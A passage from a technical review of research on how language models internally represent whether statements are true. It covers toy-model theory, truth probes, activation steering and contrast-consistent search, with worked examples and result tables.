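Most of the reduction in loss from using $T$ comes from the rare false texts, where $T$ makes the model's predictions less confident after a false statement. With 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, a model that does not use $T$ gives the correct attribute 99% of the probability, and its loss is 15.6 bits whenever a different attribute appears. A model that uses $T$ has a loss of 9 bits in the same case. Because one text in a hundred is false, this difference accounts for about 0.066 bits of the average reduction of 0.080 bits.

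The model can infer $T$ from the first pair. A mismatch between $x$ and $y$ is possible only if $T$ is 0, and a match multiplies the odds that $T$ is 1 by the number of attributes. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, pick up hidden variables like this one. It found that transformers trained only on next-token prediction linearly represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generated the data, and that these representations contain information about the future beyond the next token. If real text has something like $T$ behind it, a truth variable would be another example of such a hidden variable.

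### How one layer can compute it

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one attention layer, which averages the current token and all earlier tokens with equal weight. A matrix $W$, the only part that training changes, transforms the inputs to this average, and a normalisation step then rescales the resulting activation to a fixed length. Each token has one coordinate as an input and another as an output, and each of the three positions also has a coordinate, so 20 subjects and 20 attributes give 83 coordinates.

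Write $e$ for a token's input vector, $u$ for its unembedding vector and $p_t$ for the vector of position $t$. After training, $W$ has roughly this effect on subjects and attributes, with all four coefficients positive:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

A subject promotes the attribute that the model remembers for it. An attribute suppresses itself as an output and adds the input vector of the subject it belongs to. Any later token that attends to both receives a multiple of the sum:

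$$\zeta = \big(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\big) + \big(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\big)$$

The four terms cancel in pairs when the observed attribute matches the remembered one. Otherwise none of them cancel, and the squared length of $\zeta$ is greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

For a worked example, set all four coefficients to 3, so that averaging over three tokens leaves 1, and ignore what $W$ does to the position vectors. After "France Paris Japan", everything from the first two tokens cancels, and the activation at "Japan" is $p_3 + u_{\text{Tokyo}}$, with length $\sqrt2$. After "France Rome Japan" it is

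$$p_3 + u_{\text{Tokyo}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}} + e_{\text{Italy}} - e_{\text{France}}$$

with length $\sqrt6$. Normalisation divides each activation by its length, so the coordinate for "Tokyo" becomes 0.71 in the true case and 0.41 in the false one, where "Paris" ties with it. The model multiplies these values by $\sqrt{83}$ before the softmax. "Tokyo" then gets 94% of the probability after the true pair. After the false pair it gets about 35%, and so does "Paris".

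This holds for any $W$ with the structure above (Theorem 1). After a true first pair, the correct attribute of the second subject scores higher than every other token. After a false first pair, it ties with the leftover attribute of the first subject. This tie achieves part of the possible reduction in loss, though the ideal response would give each of the 20 attributes a probability of 5%.

By Theorem 2, no linear probe at $y$ can separate true from false pairs without the normalisation step, whatever the coefficients. The activation there is a contribution from $x$ plus a contribution from $y$, so the activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", and no weighted sum can score both true pairs above both false ones. With normalisation, a linear separator exists as long as the two lengths differ. The proof uses the position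 coordinate, which is the same in every text until normalisation divides it by the length. In the example above, where the probe sits at $x'$, this coordinate is 0.71 after a true pair and 0.41 after a false one, so a probe could separate the pairs using this coordinate alone.

### A truth direction with no word for "true"

All 40 tokens in this vocabulary are subjects or attributes. There is no "True", "False", "Yes" or "No", so there are no log-odds of affirmation for a probe to detect, and nobody can ask the model whether a statement is true. The separator in the proof is also perpendicular to every token's unembedding vector, so it isn't the difference between any two of those vectors. The direction exists because it improves the prediction of $y'$ by changing how strongly the model favours "Tokyo" after "Japan" or "Rome" after "Italy". The words it affects depend on the subject.

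The result also covers a case that Jiang and colleagues' theorems leave out, since those theorems rely on a next token that reveals the concept. The token after $y$ is a random subject and carries no information about $T$, so a truth signal at $y$ could only help with a prediction two tokens later. A truth signal at the full stop of an ordinary sentence may also help with later predictions, since a later claim might depend on whether the sentence was true.

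The miniature world shows that next-word prediction can create a truth variable without any verdict words. A model trained on the web also has to predict "True" in quizzes and "No" in interviews. It might use the same variable for this or a separate mechanism, and we can't tell which from the toy model.

### Memorisation first, truth later

So far, the attention pattern and embeddings have been fixed by hand. In a third theorem, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that two gradient steps on predicting $y$ and one on predicting $y'$ are enough to give $W$ the required structure in a simplified version of this setup. They then trained a full one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho = 0.99$.

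This model learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, giving the correct attribute a probability near 1 on both true and false texts. Truth abruptly became linearly readable, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The probability of the correct attribute began to fall on false texts at about the same time, as we would expect if the model uses the truth signal to lower its loss. As in the theory, a probe did no better than always guessing the more common class until the normalisation step.

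The probe's AUROC was 0.91 at the second subject, where the model has to predict $y'$, but only 0.57 at the first attribute, which was less expected. A one-layer model can attend to both earlier tokens from the second subject, so it doesn't need to store the first statement's truth value at the end of that statement. With three layers, the model did compute truth at the first attribute and then copy it forward in four of five runs. The three-layer model is the relevant one for probes at the statement position in large models, but the one-layer result shows that a truth variable need not be where researchers usually look for it.

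When $\rho = 1$, the model never sees a false text in training. In the theoretical analysis, which holds attention fixed, the circuit still forms and the model separates true texts from false ones, but the fully trained model shows no truth encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to attention. On true texts, the first pair only adds noise to the prediction of $y'$, so training shifts attention to the current token and the model stops using the earlier ones. They acknowledge that their calculation doesn't explain why the encoding survives when $\rho$ is slightly below 1, even at 0.999. The entropy argument does predict this pattern, because the entropy reduction is zero at $\rho = 1$ and positive everywhere below it.

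Ravfogel and colleagues found the same sequence in more ordinary networks trained on English sentences. They took facts from CounterFact, a collection of simple assertions such as where someone works, and made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind. They joined the sentences in pairs that were both true or both false, and trained small transformers of several depths on one type of fact at a time. The transformers again memorised the facts first, then developed a linear truth encoding and became more uncertain on false texts. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on an artificial vocabulary, but the clustering was still built into the data, since the two sentences in a pair always matched in truth value.

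Pythia-6.9B is a harder test because it was trained on web text that nobody had arranged. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the model's released training checkpoints a series of true or false statements and trained a probe on each checkpoint to tell whether the context was true or false. At step 20,000 the model completed 65.5% of the facts correctly and the probe's AUROC was 0.754. By the final step, 143,000, these had risen to 87.5% and 0.831, and the gap in uncertainty between false and true contexts had widened from 0.36 to 0.52. Memorisation jumped early here too, from 0.6% of the facts at step 1,000 to 43.5% at step 5,000. The truth signal grew more gradually and began to rise before memorisation had levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The signal builds up over many layers, which suggests that a large model computes it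 in some other way.

### False context and steering in LLaMA3-8B

If a large model tracks whether its context is truthful, false sentences in that context should make it less likely to complete the next fact correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B with facts about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

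They then took the mass-mean direction from true and false sentences at layer 11, multiplied it by 3, and added it to all the activations in that layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. The result helps to decide between the two explanations because a direction that only stored a leaning towards the word "True" would have no obvious reason to make "French" more likely for a French speaker. However, the paper reports no control, which would have made the experiment more convincing. When Marks and Tegmark steered a model's TRUE and FALSE labels, a direction taken from likely and unlikely text worked nearly as well as a truth direction.

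Copying could explain part of the effect of false context. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification examples with wrong labels and found attention heads in the late layers that attend to those labels and copy them. Removing five such heads closed, on average over 14 datasets, 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones. A head that copies a wrong label lowers accuracy without representing truth. However, the true sentences in the LLaMA3-8B test also contain language names, so indiscriminate copying should harm performance after both true and false context. The copying would have to be selective. For example, the model might repeat the language of a person with a similar name. Halawi and colleagues suspect that the late heads depend on information about whether each example was correct,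 in which case copying and a truth variable would be parts of the same mechanism.

The 4.55-fold drop is relative to a true context, not to no context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B even counterfactual statements can make the correct answer more probable than it is with no context. Some of the gap may therefore arise because true sentences raise that probability more than false ones do.

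Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to understand why steering can offset a misleading context. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept $c$ against its absence $c'$, and split the log-odds given a context $x$ into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}$$

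Examples in the context change the second term and steering changes the first, so the two effects add. This formula, fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted held-out answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. If "this text is truthful" behaves like such a concept, false sentences in the context lower its log-odds and the steering vector raises them again. The main experiments tested personas such as psychopathy and narcissism, so nobody has confirmed the formula for truth.

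### Truth as the most frequent attribute

In the miniature world, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in training. Because false attributes are spread evenly, the correct one is still the most frequent even when most texts are false. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 512 attributes, it follows its subject about 10% of the time, against 0.2% for each alternative. Real falsehoods are less evenly spread because people repeat the same misconceptions, and for some subjects the popular error may be more common than the fact. The circuit would then memorise the error and register the fact as a mismatch.

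Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows that a model's preference for correct answers depends largely on the errors being random. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability assigned to all the solutions his generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and he attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models did prefer correct answers to those from one false rule of a different design, so consistency alone doesn't determine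 the result. Krestnikov didn't probe activations, but his results suggest that a model has little basis for telling a coherent falsehood from an equally frequent truth.

The miniature world also has only one relation between subjects and attributes. In real text, France has a capital, a currency and a president, so the model has to retrieve the right fact before making any comparison. Real facts also constrain one another. For example, if a city is in France, it is in Europe. Even in the CounterFact runs, each model learned a single relation, so the runs don't show whether the mechanism would produce one truth direction for all relations or a separate one for each.

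### Truthful personas

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer an older explanation, based on who writes the text. They propose that truthful sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise this cluster of sources, which they call a truthful persona, can infer from the context whether a truthful source is likely to be speaking and continue the text accordingly. This account gives a reason why true statements might cluster, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify it.

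Joshi and colleagues tested their account on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on the question alone predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. The model had not yet answered, so the probe can't have been detecting whether the answer was true. They think it picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

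They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. The share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary question-answer pairs from two other datasets did not increase it. Since the training answers didn't supply the facts for the test questions, fine-tuning seems to have changed which persona the model adopts. They also note a less interesting possibility. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right reply, and the model may only have learned to give it more often.

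To connect the effect to training data, they trained a small transformer on arithmetic equations that each began with an agent's name. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents were mostly truthful about all operators and others mostly untruthful. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Probes for whether the model would answer truthfully were more accurate when it was trained on the first version and erratic when it was trained on the second. Other probes were applied to a related model whose training data contained a truthful persona. Just before the answer, they could recover both the true and the false result, whichever agent was named, so the model seems to have computed both and then selected one.

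The two accounts differ in how the model detects a falsehood. In the arithmetic world, it can tell from the agent's name. In the world of France and Paris, every subject and every attribute occurs in both true and false texts, so the model has to compare the text with what it has memorized. That comparison better explains probe results on datasets like Marks and Tegmark's cities, where true and false sentences differ only in the place names, so style can't separate them. Ordinary web text contains both kinds of evidence, and a model may use whichever is easier to learn.

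Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that models can switch between truth and plausibility during training. They showed checkpoints of OLMo3, an open model, a series of labelled claims that were obviously true or false, then asked about claims where appearance and truth conflict, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Accuracy jumped up and down during training instead of rising steadily, as if the models went by what is true at some checkpoints and by what sounds true at others. They measured the models' answers, not probe scores, so an internal truth variable might have stayed intact while the answers changed. But in the miniature world, the truth encoding keeps shaping the predictions once it has formed, while the answers of real models show no such stability.

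## What supervised probes read before and after the model is asked for a verdict

Most of the evidence for truth directions in large models starts with Marks and Tegmark. They found which activations influence LLaMA-2's verdict on a statement, trained probes on those at the end of the statement, and added the probes' directions to the model's activations to see whether its verdicts changed. The probes were trained on statements with no question attached, so whatever they detected was present before anything in the prompt called for "TRUE" or "FALSE". It could still have been a tendency to affirm the statement if asked. Later experiments that put a question into the prompt bear more directly on that possibility.

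### Which activations the verdict depends on

The experiment with Chicago and Toronto used activation patching. Copying activations from one prompt to the other changed the verdict at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. Copying the activations over the name amounts to changing the city, and those at the end of the prompt already hold the answer. That leaves the activations over the statement's last word and full stop as the ones that could hold a truth variable. The full stop is the same token in both prompts, so any difference in its activations must come from earlier words, and copying them changes the verdict several tokens before the model has to give one.

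Models don't always gather information at the end of a sentence in this way. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B did so for statements about cities and for Spanish-English translations, but the 70B model did so only for cities. Marks and Tegmark could still change the 70B model's verdicts on translations by altering activations at the end of the statement. An intervention can therefore work at a position even when patching finds little sign that the model normally relies on that position.

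They trained their probes on the full stop, not the last word, because the activation at the last word is partly about the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the problem in six small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. With a full stop at the end, both sentences finish on the same token, so a probe on the embeddings, which precede all the layers, can't separate them and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUROC averaged 0.534. Removing the full stop also made truth look more one-dimensional than it was. The gap between a full linear probe and a single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, because the difference between two words occupies a single direction in the embeddings.

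### A direction made from two averages

A mass-mean probe scores each activation $x$, after subtracting the dataset's mean, by its dot product with the difference between the two class averages:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_{\text{mm}}(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top x)$$

For new statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark correct for noise with the within-class covariance $\Sigma$:

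$$p_{\text{mm}}^{\text{iid}}(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

This is the standard linear classifier described earlier. If the two classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same boundary. The two methods differ in which vector is called the truth direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the fitted weights were proportional to $(1,-9)$, while $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ would be $(4,0)$.

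The case for preferring $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ is that it follows how activations move when a statement changes from false to true, while the fitted weights also correct for other features. A result about erasing concepts also supports the choice. It shows that if two classes have the same average, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. Projecting out $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ makes the averages equal, so it removes everything a linear probe could learn about the labels. However, it also removes anything that merely accompanies truth in the dataset, since the averages differ along those features too.

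The training statements were simple sentences about which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean in English, and how numbers compare, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To make false city statements, Marks and Tegmark sampled wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a name like "China" would not indicate whether a statement was true. Probes trained on comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller" were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models, regardless of the fitting method.

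They also showed the models labelled examples and asked them directly for a verdict, setting the threshold on P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) so that half the statements counted as true. This was a "surprisingly weak baseline". If a probe could only track the log-odds that the model would give when asked, it should have little advantage over asking. But the probe was trained on labels to find the most useful combination of thousands of coordinates, and the prompts may have suited the models badly, so the weak baseline is only a hint that the probes track something besides those log-odds.

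### Steering the verdict

For the steering test, Marks and Tegmark built prompts with two labelled translations, a third translation without a label, and a request for a verdict. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true. Write $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on true and false statements, and $PD^-_*$ for the average on false statements after the push. The normalised effect is

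$$\text{effect}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Suppose the averages are 0.5 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a gap of 0.9. A push that raises the average for false statements to 0.365 moves it by 0.765, so its effect is 0.765/0.9 = 0.85. The formula for true statements is the same with the roles reversed. An effect slightly above 1 means the push went slightly past the other group's original average.

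| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
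| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result in *MURANO*, using their own software to repeat the mass-mean test for plain and negated statements about cities on LLaMA-2-13B. They computed the direction at layer 14 and added it at two positions around the full stop in layers 8 to 14. The effects were 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original.

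The advantage of mass-mean over logistic regression is harder to interpret, because the two pushes differ in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that it would carry the probe's score from the false average to the true one. For a mass-mean probe, this gives $\mu^+-\mu^-$ itself. For a logistic probe with weights $w$, it gives only the part of that difference that lies along $w$:

$$\theta = \frac{w\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

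This vector is shorter than $\mu^+-\mu^-$ by a factor equal to the cosine between the two. If the cosine is about 0.3, as it can be for probes in other models, the logistic push is less than a third as long. Some of the gap in the 13B results may therefore come from the pushes' different lengths rather than their different directions.

A strong steering effect also doesn't show that a direction represents truth. In the 13B model, the direction from "larger than" comparisons steered translations well, but it classified only 7% of "smaller than" comparisons correctly. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but weakened its steering. The direction from likely and unlikely text also had a large steering effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are also much more probable text than false ones. They steered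 only affirmative translations. Repeating the test on negated translations, where truth and text probability usually conflict, would show which of the two the steering changes.

The steering does establish that something along these directions affects the verdict, which could be either a truth variable or a stored readiness to affirm. The two labelled examples make a readiness to affirm more plausible, because they let the model predict by the third full stop that a verdict is coming. But the direction came from bare statements, so it can't be specific to that prompt format. Steering that changed later statements, without any request for a verdict, would be better evidence of a truth variable. The closest result is the LLaMA3-8B experiment in which a truth direction made the correct language more probable.

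### Text probability and wording

Negation reverses the correlation between truth and text probability even more strongly for translations than for cities. For translations, it falls from 0.95 to −0.89, so negated translations are an especially good test of whether a probe reads only text probability.

Marks and Tegmark made their likely and unlikely text by having LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The passages read like fragments of web text, such as product reports and programming questions, so a probe trained on them could learn text probability but not truth. These probes fail where probability and truth conflict, but text probability could still contribute where the two agree.

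The wording of the statements could also reveal whether they are true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the words and short letter sequences in the same statements, without any language model. Only the amount by which a probe outscores such a classifier is evidence about the model. The classifiers scored near chance on cities (0.46) and negated cities (0.45), somewhat higher on translations (0.65), and 0.99 on "larger than" comparisons. The number words alone nearly determine whether a comparison is true, because a statement that begins with a number in the nineties usually is. Training and testing a probe on "larger than" statements therefore provides almost no evidence about the model.

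Transfer to a different dataset is a better test, because most clues from the wording don't carry over. Garg compared the floors with the accuracies of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
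| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain why probes trained on size comparisons also work on Spanish translations, but text probability could, because it almost coincides with truth in the translations. The transfer to negated translations rules out that explanation, since a probe reading text probability would rank most of them backwards. Together, these two results are the strongest evidence here that supervised probes read something that depends on factual knowledge stored in the model.

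In the table, the 13B probe was wrong on "smaller than" comparisons almost as consistently as the classifier that saw only the wording. It had probably learned whether the first number was bigger. Marks and Tegmark saw the same pattern in plots of the activations. True and false statements separated along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model. Transfer from plain to negated cities was poor for a related reason. Negation rotates the direction along which true and false statements separate.

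None of these controls helps distinguish a truth variable from log-odds. A classifier given only letters has no information about where Paris is, but a model needs that information both to represent that a statement about Paris's location is true and to answer "True" when asked.

### The same statement with and without a question

Poulis and colleagues trained separate probes on statements that stood alone and on the same statements inside a request for a verdict. They trained a probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, all instruction-tuned, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three of their nine tasks require only recalling facts, using statements about where a city is, the same statements with "not", and pairs of such statements joined by "and". Three more involve counting cities in a list, and the last three are sums with one, two or three operations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,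 the probe for plain city statements was already nearly perfect at layer 4, while the probes for sums became accurate only at much later layers.

Without a question, the prompt is just the statement, and the probe reads the activations at its full stop. The main alternative puts "Is the following correct?" on the line before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and the probe reads those at the colon. Other versions ask whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE, or whether the model can evaluate its truthfulness. In every version with a question, the probe reads the point where the model would give its verdict instead of the end of the statement.

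Truth was linearly readable both with and without a question, but along different directions. For tasks that need only factual retrieval, the two directions were almost perpendicular. For sums and counting, they were better aligned in the last layers. Probes trained under different questions were closely aligned with one another, even though one question called for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and another for "Yes" or "No".

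The transfer results matter more than the cosines, because a low cosine can be misleading. When Poulis and colleagues applied the probes from bare statements to the activations at "Answer:", AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers on plain and negated city facts. It fell a lot at all layers on the counting tasks, and less on the sums. A constant shift between the two prompts would not change AUROC, because it would change every score equally, so the ranking of the statements must have got worse.

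The cause could be the question, the word "Answer", the punctuation mark or just the extra tokens. Ending the prompt with "Answer." instead of "Answer:" made almost no difference. Poulis and colleagues then removed the word "Answer" but kept the question. Separately, they replaced the question with irrelevant text of the same length, either the instruction "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright."

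| Before the statement | After the statement | Direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Highly aligned |
| Neutral or nonsense text | "Answer:" | Low cosine at most layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Lowest cosine, nearly perpendicular for factual retrieval |

The question alone therefore barely changes the direction at the full stop. Most of the change appears when the probe reads past the answer cue, and it is largest when that cue follows a question about correctness. Poulis and colleagues' controls suggest that much of their result comes from the position the probe reads, although they describe it as an effect of instructions on the geometry of truth.

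The question itself did improve transfer between tasks. At layer 25 of the Llama model, a probe trained on one-step sums without a question reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three factual retrieval tasks. Adding a question raised this to 1.0 and took probes trained on two-step sums from weak transfer to 0.96. Neutral and nonsense text before the statement didn't produce this improvement, even with "Answer:" at the end. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped transfer from counting to factual retrieval.

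### How each explanation accounts for the change

If the model has a truth variable at the full stop, attention layers can copy it to the last token when "Answer:" arrives, because the model has to choose a word there. The copy need not use the same direction as the original, so the probes can differ. Sums and facts would share a direction more fully after the question because they now serve the same purpose. This account is also consistent with the question alone leaving the direction at the full stop intact, because a variable used for many predictions shouldn't depend on one kind of request.

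The if-asked log-odds fit equally well. On this account, the model's activations at the full stop encode how strongly it would affirm the statement if asked, and the model converts this into a preference for a word once the cue arrives. The experiment doesn't favor either account, because both allow the model to store a quantity in one form and express it in another.

Current log-odds fit the results less well. They depend on an output direction that is the same at every position, so if the probes at both positions read these log-odds, the probes should point in similar directions near the output and transfer well there. The probes for city facts were nearly perpendicular, which is evidence against this to the extent that cosine similarity is reliable. The argument doesn't cover the middle layers, where the path from an activation to the output depends on the position. It is also weaker for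 sums and counting, where the probes pointed in more similar directions in the last layers.

The agreement between different questions doesn't establish that the probes read truth rather than particular words. "True" and "Yes" have partly overlapping output directions, so two probes could agree while each reads its own pair of words. The question about being able to evaluate a statement could have been more informative. Taken literally, it deserves a "Yes" whether the statement is true or false, so a probe that still recovered truth would be reading something other than the answer. But the models may have taken the question as a request for a verdict, and we can't tell because Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers.

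The training data must include cases where the true label and the expected answer differ to separate the explanations. If the model reads the questions in this experiment as requests for a verdict, they all pair true statements with an affirmative reply, so a probe at "Answer:" gets the same training labels whether we call it a truth probe or a verdict probe. The ally trials in Jayabahu's secret-bit game have the same problem, so adding more of them wouldn't help.

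In that game, two changes separate the bit from the output token. Training on both allies and rivals separates the bit from the answer the model should give, and drawing two new letters on every trial to stand for 0 and 1 separates that answer from the output token. In one version with Mistral-7B, probes at the last layer then recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 and the letter the model should output with 0.975. A model can therefore represent both the truth and the letter it should output at the same position, and linear probes can distinguish them. But because the prompt states the bit, the first probe may only be detecting a copy of the input.

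The same test could be run on city statements by putting "Is the following incorrect?" before each one, so that a true statement already calls for "No" when the model reaches the full stop. If a probe trained on bare statements then reverses, it is tracking the answer the model is preparing. If it still follows the truth, the log-odds account can be kept only by assuming that the probe tracks the answer to some other, neutral question that nobody has asked. Jang and colleagues ran a similar test with reversed questions at the verdict position, and their results depended on the layer.

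### A closing phrase for longer conversations

When a false statement appears inside a conversation, the last token may come well after it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested this case with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They put 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three kinds of short conversation that end with the assistant making the claim, and into longer versions that continue with unrelated small talk. The conversations were prewritten, so a "lie" here is a false sentence in the assistant's part, not one the model generated.

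Probes trained on bare statements worked fairly well on the short conversations, including on topics they had not seen. They did very poorly on the longer ones, as did probes trained on a short conversation. This counts against the simplest version of the truth-variable explanation, in which the model registers a falsehood and keeps that information in the same form at all later tokens. The information may still exist at the last token in another direction, or only at the tokens of the false sentence. When plotted, the Llama model's activations for the longer conversations had a very different shape from those for the short ones.

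Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly for all three formats in both models, though some transfers between short formats got slightly worse. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the gain therefore comes from ending every text the same way, and the rest from asking the model to think about truth.

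This resembles the result for "Answer:", where irrelevant text also shifted the direction, but less than a question about correctness did. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens think the phrase draws the model's attention back to the false claim. It would also make the model prepare a verdict at the token where the probe reads, and the better transfer could come from that verdict. The difference matters for a lie detector, because if the model would answer the closing question falsely, the probe's score might be wrong too. The probe also can't yet judge a single new conversation, because the researchers subtracted the average activation separately for each format and topic, which requires a batch of similar conversations.

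## What contrast-consistent search finds

The probes in the previous section needed people to label statements as true or false. Those labels may repeat human mistakes, and people can't supply them for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to avoid the need for labels. Logically, "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. CCS searches the activations for a direction that satisfies this constraint, on the assumption that few features other than truth do.

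### The method, step by step

CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair by adding each answer, so $x^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but CCS doesn't use a label that marks which one. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

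The most obvious difference between these activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts from each activation the average for its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a probability of being true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x) + b)$. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

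$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when either probability is near zero.

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. A probe that gives both texts 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0, but its confidence loss is 0.25. A probe that gives both texts 0 has no confidence loss and a consistency loss of 1.

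CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. In the example, the average is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$, so CCS predicts "Yes".

However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". If we replace every probability $p$ with $1-p$, the example pair becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and its loss falls to 0.02. It falls only because the confidence term measures closeness to 0 but not closeness to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this asymmetry by taking the minimum over $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. Both versions of the pair then have a loss of 0.02.

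Burns and colleagues chose the probe's sign by scoring it both ways on the test set and keeping the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

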